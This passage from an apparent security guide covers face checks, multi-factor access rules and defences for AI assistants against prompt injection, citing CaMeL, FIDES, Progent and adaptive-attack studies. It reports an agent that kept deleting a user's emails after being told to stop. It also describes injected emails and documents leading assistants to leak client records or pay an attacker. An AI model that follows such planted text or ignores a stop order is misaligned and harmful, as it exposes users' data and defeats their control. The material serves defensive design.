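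Errors are most likely to coincide when the models share training data or a design, or were derived from the same model. One network on RobustBench was an extension of another defended network. It scored 71.28% in the standard test, but 64.20% once testers also tried attacks made on the original. Using different designs doesn't guarantee that errors will be independent. Li describes a malware detector in which three different kinds of model voted. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 67.5% under attack. Retraining on attack samples raised it to 83.9% or 90.4%, depending on how many samples were used. In the study of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, combining several filters also failed to stop adaptive attacks.

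Checks that use different sensors are more independent than two models using the same sensor, because the attacker has to produce two kinds of physical evidence. Microsoft's colour-camera fix works this way. Two neural networks given the same infrared video would both have detected a moving face.

The rule for combining the models' decisions also matters. If each of two models wrongly refuses the owner 3% of the time, requiring both to accept can refuse her up to 6% of the time. Letting either model grant access avoids that, but an attacker then needs to fool only the weaker one. Some combinations are meant mainly to recover accuracy. One on the leaderboard pairs an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.19% on unaltered pictures, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, below that of the best single network.

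### Abstaining when unsure

A model can return no decision when its score is close to the threshold. If the laptop required a PIN whenever a face scored between 0.65 and 0.75, the owner's brother, who scores 0.72, would no longer get in with his face alone. This is easy to add and works well against accidental matches.

Abstention works only on attacks that leave the model with low confidence. It does much less against a good attack, because a fooled model often gives its wrong answer with high confidence, as Cylance's did for the password-stealing tool.

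Attackers can also make a classifier unsure on purpose. Cohen and colleagues let their smoothed classifier abstain when the vote among noisy copies of an image was too close. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can force it to abstain much more often, even with a change inside the guaranteed radius. If the system asks for a PIN when the classifier abstains, someone who has stolen the owner's PIN could use this to get in.

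If the accounting firm's email filter abstained on 1% of messages, a person would have to check 80 a day. The filter must hold those messages until someone has read them. If it delivered them instead, as it now does after a timeout, an attacker would only need to make the filter abstain to get a message through.

### Hiding scores and limiting tries

Returning only yes or no takes almost no effort and hides the scores that an attacker could use to improve a picture step by step. The owner can still record the scores privately, and a run of near misses in that record may reveal an attack.

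But a yes-or-no answer still gives an attacker information. Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, got past a face authentication system in under 130 queries without seeing its scores or having a picture of the victim. Their program trained an imitation of the system from its answers, then used LIME, a tool for explaining models' decisions, to choose which parts of a picture to alter next. The attacker in this study could submit data directly, and someone in front of a real camera would have less control over the input.

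Limiting the number of tries would make this attack harder. NIST's cap of 50 or 100 failures might have stopped it on a single account, and a cap of five almost certainly would have. But an attacker who can open new accounts could use 26 of them, with five tries each, to make 130 queries to the same model. The system should also count tries by device and network address, and monitor the total. The drawback of a strict limit is that anyone can lock the owner out of face login by failing on purpose.

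Neither measure helps if the attacker can practise on his own copy of the product or on a similar model.

### What to buy first

For a face check with a real camera, I would first spend money on a second sensor that measures something different, such as depth, and require both to agree. This addresses photos, screens and recordings, which are easier for most attackers than calculated patterns. At the same time, I would hide scores and cap tries at about five, because both measures cost very little. Next, I would add a PIN for borderline scores. Adversarial training is worth buying if patterned glasses got through the spoof test, provided the supplier trains on patterns like those. Smoothing comes last, because a camera already blurs most of the tiny changes that smoothing protects against. If an attacker can inject exact pixels, I would spend the money on blocking the injection instead, since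 he could inject a video of the owner just as easily.

A content filter has no sensor to improve, so the best first step is to retrain it regularly on strong attacks designed for it, using labels that outsiders can't influence. After that, the firm should add a check that uses different evidence, such as running a file in an emulator, and have the filter hold doubtful messages. The firm should hide the filter's scores from the start. Smoothing for small pixel changes helps little here, because an attacker can rewrite a whole email and keep its purpose.

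Improving a model can leave a firm worse off if the firm removes another control as a result. The accounting firm's filter misses 0.5% of malicious emails, or two a day. Suppose each of these would make the assistant take a harmful action, and an employee who reviews its actions stops nine in ten of the harmful ones. One harmful action then gets through every five days. If a new filter misses only 0.1% and the firm drops the review to pay for it, two get through every five days. The harm doubles even though the filter misses one-fifth as many emails, and that is before attackers start designing emails for the new model.

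## Requiring more than the model's approval

Even the best models in the previous section let some attacks through, so a designer also has to ensure that one wrong approval isn't enough to grant access. The usual way is to make access also depend on something the model doesn't control, such as possession of a particular phone or a permission recorded in a database.

### Two principles from 1975

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for building secure computer systems. A modern review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, calls them the classic list. Two of the principles apply directly to machine-learning checks.

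Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. When the customer holds one key to a safe-deposit box and the bank holds the other, nobody can open it by deceiving only one of them. Requiring both a face match and a secret stored in a phone applies this principle. Requiring two face matchers to approve the same picture applies it only nominally, since one good fake may pass both.

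A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless certain conditions are met. The alternative is to list the reasons for refusing and let everyone else in. A legitimate user refused by an overly strict condition will complain, but an intruder who gets in because someone forgot a reason to refuse will keep quiet. The rule that refuses contractors has this second problem, because it grants access once someone deletes the word "contractor".

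The modern review illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The accounting firm's door should likewise stay locked from outside when the face check crashes but still let people leave. The firm's email filter does the opposite by delivering unchecked mail after 30 seconds.

The way a comparison is written can decide whether a learned check grants or refuses access when it fails. A faulty model sometimes returns "not a number", a special value that makes any greater-than or less-than comparison false in most programming languages. The rule "refuse if the score is below 0.70" then lets the person in, while "grant if the score is above 0.70" keeps the person out. A tester can see whether the check grants access after a failure by trying an empty picture, a simulated timeout and an invalid score.

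### Reliance on a single factor

MITRE's *CWE-654* describes the weakness that separation of privilege is meant to prevent, which is relying "exclusively, or to a large extent" on one condition, object or entity to decide whether to grant access. Its main example is a login that needs only a password. The accounting firm's door also fits, because it opens for a face match alone. The words "to a large extent" also cover systems whose second condition stops hardly anyone, such as the sender's signature that the firm's email filter requires.

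According to MITRE, an attacker who steals or imitates the one factor gains the user's identity, and the owner may later be unable to tell the attacker's actions from the user's. MITRE also discourages calling this weakness "separation of privilege", because others use that term for dividing a program into compartments.

The entry's main remedy is to require several checks at the same time before a critical operation. MITRE calls successive checks "weaker but helpful" without explaining why. One reason they are weaker is that an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose he has 20 fake faces, one of which works, and 20 likely PINs, one of which is right. If the system takes the face and the PIN together and returns a single yes or no, he may need to try all 400 combinations. If it confirms the face before asking for the PIN, he needs at most 40 tries. Successive checks also let an attacker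 benefit from passing only some of them. For example, someone who gets through an office door can reach the laptops inside, even if he can't unlock them.

### Combining checks with AND and OR

Two checks joined by AND must both accept. Two joined by OR give the attacker a choice. If he can beat one check with probability a and the other with probability b, and the two are independent, his chances are

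AND: ab

OR: a + b − ab.

If an attacker has a 7% chance of passing one check and a 5% chance of passing another, and the checks are independent, he has a 0.35% chance of getting in when the system requires both (AND) and an 11.65% chance when it accepts either (OR). Adding a check with OR can never make a system harder to enter, however good the check is.

Most real systems mix AND and OR. A banking app might require the phone AND (the owner's face OR a PIN), and the bank might then add OR a recovery link sent by email. Writing out the whole expression quickly shows the weakest route, which is often in a part of the product that another team built. MITRE's real cases under CWE-654 include a chat application that skipped a validation step whenever a central login service was on, which removed the second factor from its two-factor login.

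### A strong login with a weak way back in

Suppose a criminal targets 10,000 customers of a bank and tries one fake face on each. The face check accepts 7% of fakes. He can get hold of the phones of 0.5% of the customers, and he can already read the email of 2%. (Apart from the 7%, these numbers are invented, and the PIN is left out for simplicity.)

| What the bank requires | Accounts he can open |
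|---|---|
| A face match | 700 |
| A face match and the customer's phone | 3.5 |
| The same, or a recovery link sent by email | 203 |
| The same, with a face check that accepts only 1% of fakes | 200 |
| The 7% face check and phone, or an emailed code plus a second kind of code | 13.5 |

Requiring the phone cuts the losses by a factor of 200. The recovery link undoes nearly all of that reduction, and with the link in place, a face check seven times as good saves only three accounts. The last row assumes that the attacker can obtain the second code for one in 20 of the customers whose email he reads. Fixing the recovery route prevents far more losses than improving the model, and it needs no machine learning.

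Temoshok and colleagues include a rule much like the one in the last row in the US government's guidelines. To recover an account that normally needs two factors, a user can provide recovery codes obtained by two of three methods: a code saved at sign-up, a code sent to the user's own address or phone, and a code sent to a trusted contact. A text message and an email both count as the second method, so they don't qualify together, which is sensible because a stolen phone often receives both. The user can instead combine one code with a login factor she still has, or repeat the original identity check. Every recovery must also trigger a notification.

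If a repeated identity check consists of a selfie and a photographed document, a model may again be the only thing keeping an attacker out of the account. In the Department of Homeland Security's tests, some document checks accepted more than 10% of forgeries.

### Checks that fail together

The small number in the second row of the table depends on the phone and the face being separate problems for the attacker. But the accounting firm's door and laptops both check a face, so a mask that works on the door will probably work on a laptop too.

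Checks that share a device have the same problem. Many people's phones run the face check, receive the text message with the login code and stay logged in to their email. A thief who takes an unlocked phone gets both the code and the email. Malicious software that controls the phone's operating system may be able to read the code and feed a forged picture to the face check. For this reason, Android classifies biometric checks partly by whether they prevent an attacker who controls the operating system from reading the raw face data or inserting false data.

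A reviewer can compare the checks in pairs and look for a single theft, fake or software flaw that would defeat both. If she finds one, she should count the pair as roughly one check. Moving one of the decisions to a server or a separate chip helps against software flaws. To protect against theft, the second check has to use something people know, or something they don't carry with the phone.

### A model that may refuse but not grant

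In a veto arrangement, fixed rules decide who is eligible for access, and the model can only refuse a request or require more proof. The system grants access only when both the rules and the model approve. An attacker who completely fools the model gets only the access that the rules alone would allow.

The folder-risk model from the second section became dangerous when someone used its "low risk" rating to approve requests. If the model had only a veto, a manager would still approve every request, and the model could only send some back or require a second signature. The firm would lose the time savings it wanted, which makes this arrangement hard to keep.

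Wrong refusals are the other drawback. Suppose the firm pays 2,000 invoices a month, and four fraudulent ones satisfy all the fixed rules. A model stops three of the four and also stops 2% of the honest invoices. Staff then have to check 43 invoices, 40 of which are fine. At ten minutes each, that takes about seven hours a month to prevent three frauds, which is worthwhile for large invoices but not for small ones. If the firm responds to the model's flag by asking for more proof, such as by calling the supplier's known number, honest suppliers suffer only a delay.

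Staff who see 40 false alarms for every three real ones will be tempted to click "approve anyway". With that override, a request succeeds if either the model or an employee approves it, so an attacker needs only an impatient employee. The override should therefore require its own evidence, such as a note of who answered the supplier's phone. Attackers can also trigger refusals to disrupt a business, though this gains them no access.

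The arrangement works only where the fixed rules are good enough to run the system alone. An employer can write such rules because it knows who works in which department. But a website that has to keep out children often has only the date of birth the visitor typed. If an age estimate from the visitor's face couldn't grant access there, every adult would have to show a document or a payment card.

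### When NIST allows biometrics

The US guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, permit a biometric check only together with a physical authenticator, meaning a device that proves it holds a particular secret. Their two strongest reasons are that the false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation and that faces and fingerprints aren't secret. They add that a biometric comparison gives a probability, while the other factors give a definite answer. That is a weak reason by itself, since a biometric check with a tiny probability of error can be safer than a PIN that someone wrote on a note. Techniques for cancelling a stolen biometric template and issuing a new one exist, but few products offer them. Storing people's biometric data, especially in one central place, also creates privacy risks.

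The guidelines also require liveness detection for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises. They ban voice comparison entirely. They give no reason where they state the ban, but reporters have used cloned voices to get into bank accounts, which is reason enough. The system must check the face again for each login, and unlocking the phone doesn't count, so someone who picks up an unlocked phone still has to pass a check. The guidelines also recommend matching on the user's own device, because a central server lets an attacker target many accounts from one place.

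Users must always have an alternative that doesn't involve biometrics. This adds an OR to the access rule, which becomes "the device AND (the face OR a PIN)". The OR is safe in that position because a person who can't or won't use the face check still needs the device, and so does an attacker who has guessed the PIN.

These rules cover logins over a network and exclude entry to buildings, so they don't apply to the accounting firm's door. The reasoning behind them is still relevant, because a face is no more secret at a door than on a website. A badge would give the firm a physical factor.

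### How Android ties privileges to test results

Android sorts biometric checks into three classes by how well they resist fakes, and gives the more resistant classes more privileges. All three classes have the same limit on accepting random strangers, 1 in 50,000.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted overall | Up to 7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Must resist a takeover of the operating system | Yes | Yes | No |
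| Longest time before the phone demands a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Earlier demand for a PIN, pattern or password | None listed | After 4 idle hours or 3 failures | After 4 idle hours or 3 failures |
| Apps can use it to confirm the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apps can use it to release stored keys | Yes | No | No |

The time limits give a thief less time to make a fake, but they don't make the fake less likely to work. If an owner enters her PIN only when the phone requires it, and the theft happens at a random moment, the thief has an average of 36 hours left with a Class 3 check and at most about 12 with the others. A thief who needs a week to make a mask won't finish before the phone requires the PIN.

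A check can qualify as Class 3 even if it accepts up to 40% of one particular type of fake, as long as its overall rates stay within the limits. Google strongly recommends accepting no more than 7% of each type. A bank that relies on the class should ask the phone's maker for the highest acceptance rate for any one type.

The Android Developers Blog post *Lockscreen and authentication improvements in Android 11* (2020) explains the reasoning behind this design. Google treats the PIN, pattern or password as the primary way in, and a user can't set up a fingerprint or face without one. It ranks biometrics second because defences against fakes are "mitigations, not preventions". It ranks signals from the surroundings third, such as a paired Bluetooth device or a trusted location. These used to unlock the phone, so a thief could open one by driving it past the owner's home. Since Android 10,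 they can only keep an unlocked phone open, for at most four hours. Other designers could limit a weak model in the same way, letting it only prolong a session that a stronger check started.

A PIN alone still opens the phone at any time, so the face check adds a second way in. A thief who has watched the owner type her PIN can unlock the phone without using a mask to fool the face check. The hardware limits guessing by imposing a delay after every five wrong PINs.

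### Releasing a key instead of saying yes

The last row of the table matters most to a bank. A check that returns "yes" depends on other code to act on the answer, and an attacker who can change that code, or forge the message, doesn't have to fool the model at all. A check that releases a cryptographic key is harder to bypass. A typical design works like this:

1. When the customer signs up, a protected chip in her phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in the chip and the bank receives the public one.
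2. The chip records that it may use the private key only after a successful biometric match.
3. For each login or payment, the bank sends a new random number, along with details such as the amount and the recipient.
4. The phone checks her face, and the chip signs what the bank sent.
5. The bank verifies the signature with the public key.

If a criminal removes the face check from the app, the chip produces no signature and the bank refuses the payment. An app can protect stored files the same way by encrypting them with such a key. If it only hides them behind a yes-or-no screen, anyone who gets around the screen can read them. Key release also addresses the objection that an attacker could forge the word "passed" when the face check runs on his own phone, because he can't forge the signature without the key.

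The chip's signature protects the matcher's answer on its way to the bank but does not make it correct. If the matcher accepts a mask as the user's face, the chip still signs and the bank receives a valid signature. The design's security also depends on where the key is stored. In the standard mode of Windows Hello, a local administrator could decrypt the secret that a face match was supposed to release.

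If one match makes the key available for several minutes, malicious software can use the key for other payments in that time. Keys that need a new check for every use suit payments better, and Android 11 extended its support for them. Some devices also report whether the user passed a face or PIN check before the key was used. If a device reports that there was no such check, the US guidelines require the server to treat the login as having only one factor.

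### People whom the check refuses

Any system that requires a learned check to pass needs another route for the people it wrongly rejects, and there may be many of them. The US General Services Administration, which runs the government login service Login.gov, took part in a test of five products that compare a selfie with an identity document. According to Government Executive (2024), even the best product wrongly rejected about 10% of real people with their real documents. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that the worst rejected 53.1%. Nearly 4,000 volunteers took part. Two of the products treated all demographic groups equitably, and two performed poorly for at least one group.

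An average rate also may not show who these people are. An FNMR of 3% could mean that everyone fails three times in 100, so a second try usually works, or that 3% of people fail every time. Face Equality International, a campaign group, surveyed people with facial differences in 2024. Among those who had tried automatic passport gates, 27% said the gates always worked for them and 12% said they never worked. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but this pattern is still very different from random errors that a retry would fix.

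Futurism's *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face* describes a woman whose driving-licence photo the system kept rejecting. Liveness checks can also exclude people. The British site Interface points out that some people with scarring or Moebius syndrome, which paralyses facial muscles, have difficulty when asked to blink. The newsletter article *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* argues that nobody has rigorously measured how badly age estimation fails on disabled people's faces.

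Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Failures in Face Recognition*, called for "easy-to-access backup systems". Some existing backups have been hard to reach. The Markup recounts how the journalist Brian Krebs failed the automated check of ID.me, which verified identities for the US tax authority, and then faced a wait of three hours and 27 minutes for a video call. More than two dozen states were also using ID.me to screen for unemployment fraud, so its failures kept people from benefits they needed.

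A backup check can be easy to use and still hard to cheat. Login.gov, for example, offers an in-person check as well as remote ones. A clerk who examines the physical document has evidence that the selfie check lacked, while a call-centre worker who asks for a date of birth has less evidence than the selfie check provides. The reviewer should test the backup as thoroughly as the main route, because an attacker can deliberately fail the face check to reach it.

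### Reviewers who trust the score

Sending doubtful cases to a person may add little protection if the reviewer relies on the model's judgment. A reviewer who sees the same picture as the model, with "98% match" printed under it, may just agree. In the folder example, the manager's review cut the share of improper requests that got through from 2% to 0.2%. If she came to trust the score and approved nine in ten of the improper requests the model rated low risk, 1.8% would get through, almost as many as with no manager.

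The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a face recognition system linked him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The picture could never have supported a reliable identification. Nobody was trying to gain access in this case, but the officers treated the model's output as the evidence, and a reviewer at a bank could make the same mistake.

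A firm can reduce reviewers' deference to the model by having them record their own judgement before they see the score, and by giving them evidence the model didn't have, such as the result of a call to a known phone number. It can also slip known fakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers almost never disagree with the model, their review isn't working as a separate check.

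### The documents behind Discord's age appeals

Human review also creates a store of evidence that somebody can steal. Discord users who disagreed with a decision about their age could appeal and send a photo of an identity document. In 2025 an intruder broke into a customer-service company that Discord used and demanded a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) said that about 70,000 users might have had such photos exposed. The harm came from the appeal process and did not require anyone to fool a model.

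Discord dropped the company. In February 2026, Discord delayed its worldwide age checks to add other options, and its *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* required suppliers of face estimation to run it entirely on the user's device. The pictures then can't leak from a server, but the result is easier to forge because the user controls the hardware. That is probably the right trade for an age limit on a chat platform, but it wouldn't be for a bank.

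In September 2026 Discord went further and began to estimate users' age groups from signals such as how long an account has existed. It says more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. Accounts without enough evidence count as "unconfirmed" and can't open adult content, which is a fail-safe default. An adult with an unconfirmed account can choose among several proofs, including a credit card. This helps users who dislike face scans, but any one proof is enough, so a teenager with a parent's card doesn't have to fool the face scan. The automatic estimate also grants adult access to most users without any further check. Discord has accepted a weaker check so that it can collect far fewer documents, which is defensible because wrongly admitting a user does limited harm.

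### The case against more checks

Critics argue that extra factors can reduce security by driving people away. Some users have no smartphone, or share one. Others lose the second factor and have to use the recovery process, which may be the weakest part of the system. Employees also prop doors open when they find them tiresome to use.

Google's figures give this argument some support. The Android Developers Blog reports that screen lock use is on average 20% higher on devices that offer biometrics. Phones with fingerprint readers may attract more careful owners, so the reader may not account for the whole difference, but the effect is plausible. With biometrics, people also type their PINs less often in public, where a thief can watch.

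An invented example shows how a weaker lock can keep thieves out of more phones if more owners use it. Suppose 1,000 phones are stolen. With a strict PIN-only lock, thieves get into 1% of locked phones, but 30% of owners find the lock annoying and use none, so thieves get into 307 phones in total. With a lock that also accepts a face, thieves get into 8% of locked phones, but only 10% of owners go without a lock, so the total is 172.

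This argument is good for unlocking a phone with a face, where the realistic alternative is often no lock at all. It is much weaker for approving a large payment. For payments, the second factor can be the phone itself, which the customer hardly notices because she is already holding it. People without a smartphone can use a small hardware key or a card. A bank can also require extra checks only when more is at stake. For example, it could require the phone and a face to view a balance, and also a PIN to pay someone new.

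The obvious addition at the accounting firm's door is a badge. If 2% of its 1,000 employees forget theirs, reception has to check 20 people a day. The receptionist needs a quick, reliable way to do this, such as staff photos on her screen and a call to a colleague upstairs. Otherwise she will start waving through anyone who looks familiar, and a stranger will again need to fool only one check.

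## Limiting the damage when a filter is fooled

The accounting firm's email filter lets through about two malicious messages a day, and the assistant won't always ignore them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model from 2025, when attackers hid instructions in material it read while coding. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A designer should therefore assume that the assistant will sometimes follow hostile text, and limit in advance what that text can make it do.

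### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply here. Least privilege means that a person or program has only the permissions its current job requires. The firm's assistant breaks this principle because its shared account can open every client's records. Suppose the firm limited the assistant to the records of whichever client sent the email it is handling. An attacker writing from his own address would get no records, and one who had taken over a client's mailbox would get only that client's records, even if the firm had 2,000 clients. The firm would gain this protection without improving the filter or the model.

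Complete mediation means that the system checks every attempted action against the permissions in force at that moment. If the system checks only at login, an employee who loses a permission at noon can keep using it until she logs out. For an AI assistant, the check belongs between the model and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues cite three classic requirements for such a check: it always runs, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

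Adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions is not enough to limit the damage. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

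An assistant can leak data to an attacker when one session combines private data, text that outsiders can write, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" when commenting on Ravia's account of EchoLeak, which had all three.

Suppose an email asks the firm's assistant to send the attacker another client's tax return. If the filter passes the email and the model follows the request, the outcome depends on what else the assistant can do.

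| Setup | Result of the hostile email |
|---|---|
| All three conditions | The attacker receives the tax return |
| No private data: the assistant sorts mail and answers routine questions | The attacker gets a strange reply |
| No untrusted text: the assistant works with the firm's own records and never reads incoming mail | Nothing, because the email never reaches it |
| No way out: the assistant reads mail and records but can only show text to staff | An employee may see a misleading answer |

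Each removal takes away something the firm wanted, and each is harder than it looks. Files that clients upload are also untrusted text, and data can leave through a calendar invitation, a shared folder or a web address that the browser loads automatically. Closing every such route still doesn't protect against an assistant that can delete files or pay invoices, since those actions can do harm without sending data to anyone.

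The firm could keep most of the functions by dividing the work between two assistants. The first reads the mail, has no access to records, and fills in a form with one of eight request types. Ordinary code adds the client's number from the verified sender address. The second assistant sees only the form and opens that client's records. A hostile email can make the first assistant choose the wrong type, but the email's text can't reach the second assistant. Adding a "notes" field to the form would undo this separation.

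### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar separation within a single task. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the latest email from a client and send the summary to her colleague Priya. Going by the description in Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the system would work like this:

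1. A planning model sees the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, has it summarised and sends the result to Priya.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. Hostile text can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program.
3. The software running the program labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it. The summary inherits the email's labels.
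4. Before each tool call, a fixed rule checks the labels. It might refuse to send private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

The last step is necessary because a correct plan can still use bad data. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the address in the email", the attacker could have supplied the address.

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues used to test filters. Under attack, the assistant completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the model processed and wrote almost three times as much text.

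The protection can fail when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, gave each of three assistants its own copy of CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging assistant, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A hostile line in the database therefore became part of that instruction, and the messaging assistant emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

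The team's fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In the team's wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and 0.0% with the fix. The gap is small on average, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that also relies on labels. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev can read another, only Ben and Chloe can receive a summary of both. One fixed rule blocks important actions that the assistant chose after reading untrusted text. Another stops the assistant from sending data to people who aren't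 allowed to read it.

Some tasks require the assistant to learn something from an email before choosing its next step, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if the email asks for one. FIDES can have a model without tools read the email and answer "yes" or "no", then show the planner only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The team left this feature out of its AgentDojo tests.

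In those tests, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The zero somewhat overstates the protection a firm could expect, because the team marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a firm has to decide without seeing the attacks first. When nobody was attacking, FIDES with its rules on also completed fewer tasks than the ordinary assistant (59% versus 75% for office work, and 52.5% versus 98.8% for banking).

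*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an assistant may use and with what inputs. A language model writes these rules from the user's request, and ordinary code enforces them. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in a certain email, and at first the assistant may only search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post messages. A logic program compares the new rules with the old ones, accepts changes that only remove permissions, and holds any that add them for approval. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the assistant can't do so unless someone approves a rule for sending email.

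On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every new permission approved automatically. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of the updates to the rules involved new permissions, so the reviewer had little to do. But Progent doesn't track where data came from. If a rule allows messages to Priya, Progent may allow one even if a hostile email supplied the text.

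### Criticism and adaptive tests

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that the headline results for all these systems came from tests using fixed sets of attacks, chosen before the defences existed. Twelve earlier defences had looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them. Narisetty's team acknowledges exceptions, such as Progent, whose developers had already tried to deceive the model that writes its rules.

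The team also ran its own test of Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack that disguised the harmful action as a necessary, pre-approved step succeeded 2.6% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence of safety, because the disguise may also have made the assistant less likely to act. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which bases its security tools on this approach, but they state these limits clearly.

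They also list harms that such systems don't prevent even when they work as designed:

- A hostile document can produce a misleading summary, and an employee may act on it.
- An employee who pastes an attacker's text into her own request gives it the label "trusted".
- The assistant's actions can reveal private facts. If it emails an outsider only when a client's balance is above a certain sum, the arrival of the email discloses that.

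*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader adaptive test. A language model wrote an attack, was given its success rate, and revised it over six rounds. The table shows the results for two of the five assistants. PIGuard is a filter, and ROPE, which was built by some of the same researchers, is a system that checks where sensitive values came from.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attacks that succeeded |
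|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on both assistants, so the criticism was right about filters. The systems with rules outside the model resisted attacks much better. CaMeL never let through more than 1.8% of attacks on any of the five assistants, but it usually prevented more ordinary work than any other defence. With GPT-5.4-mini, seven of 389 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and six against Progent, and the assistant completed far more tasks with Progent, so Progent looks like the better choice for that assistant. The attacker in this test didn't know which defence was in place, so an attacker who specifically targets the labels or the rule-writing model might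 do better.

### Lost functions and rules that someone must write

These systems work best when the assistant can plan a task before reading anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks for which it can't, such as a purchase where the checkout page asks the buyer to log in first. Across four models, unprotected assistants completed 10% to 60% of the tasks. With Progent they completed 3% to 25%. With CaMeL they completed none, so the fact that no attack succeeded is weak evidence that CaMeL can protect a working assistant. Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL needs extensive rules for each group of tasks, so a team willing to write them might get a better result.

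Badly fitting rules may give no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent made no measurable difference to security when tested on assistants that type commands into a computer, although the researchers limit that conclusion to their own adaptations of the two systems. Command lines are hard to restrict because one short command can run a script that does almost anything.

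The firm can reduce the problem by giving the assistant narrower jobs. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 54% of the time when the user told the assistant to follow any instructions in a document, but 17% of the time when the user specified the action and its details. A request to pay a bill falls between these extremes. In one case, the attacker put his own account number on the bill without adding any instructions. The filter did not flag the bill, and the assistant paid him. A fixed rule that allows payments only to accounts already on the supplier list would have stopped the payment.

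### Approval requests that people stop reading

When a rule can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents rely heavily on asking users and largely lack the fixed enforcement that researchers propose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

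The technology blog Hyrax describes a test that gives better evidence. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, which is a good reason to prefer it to a tired person. But using it makes a learned check responsible for the decision again, and it missed about one command in nine.

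Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. About 60% of the improper actions went through, compared with roughly 40% in a group that approved or refused each action. A firm should therefore set "never" rules itself for actions that no employee needs.

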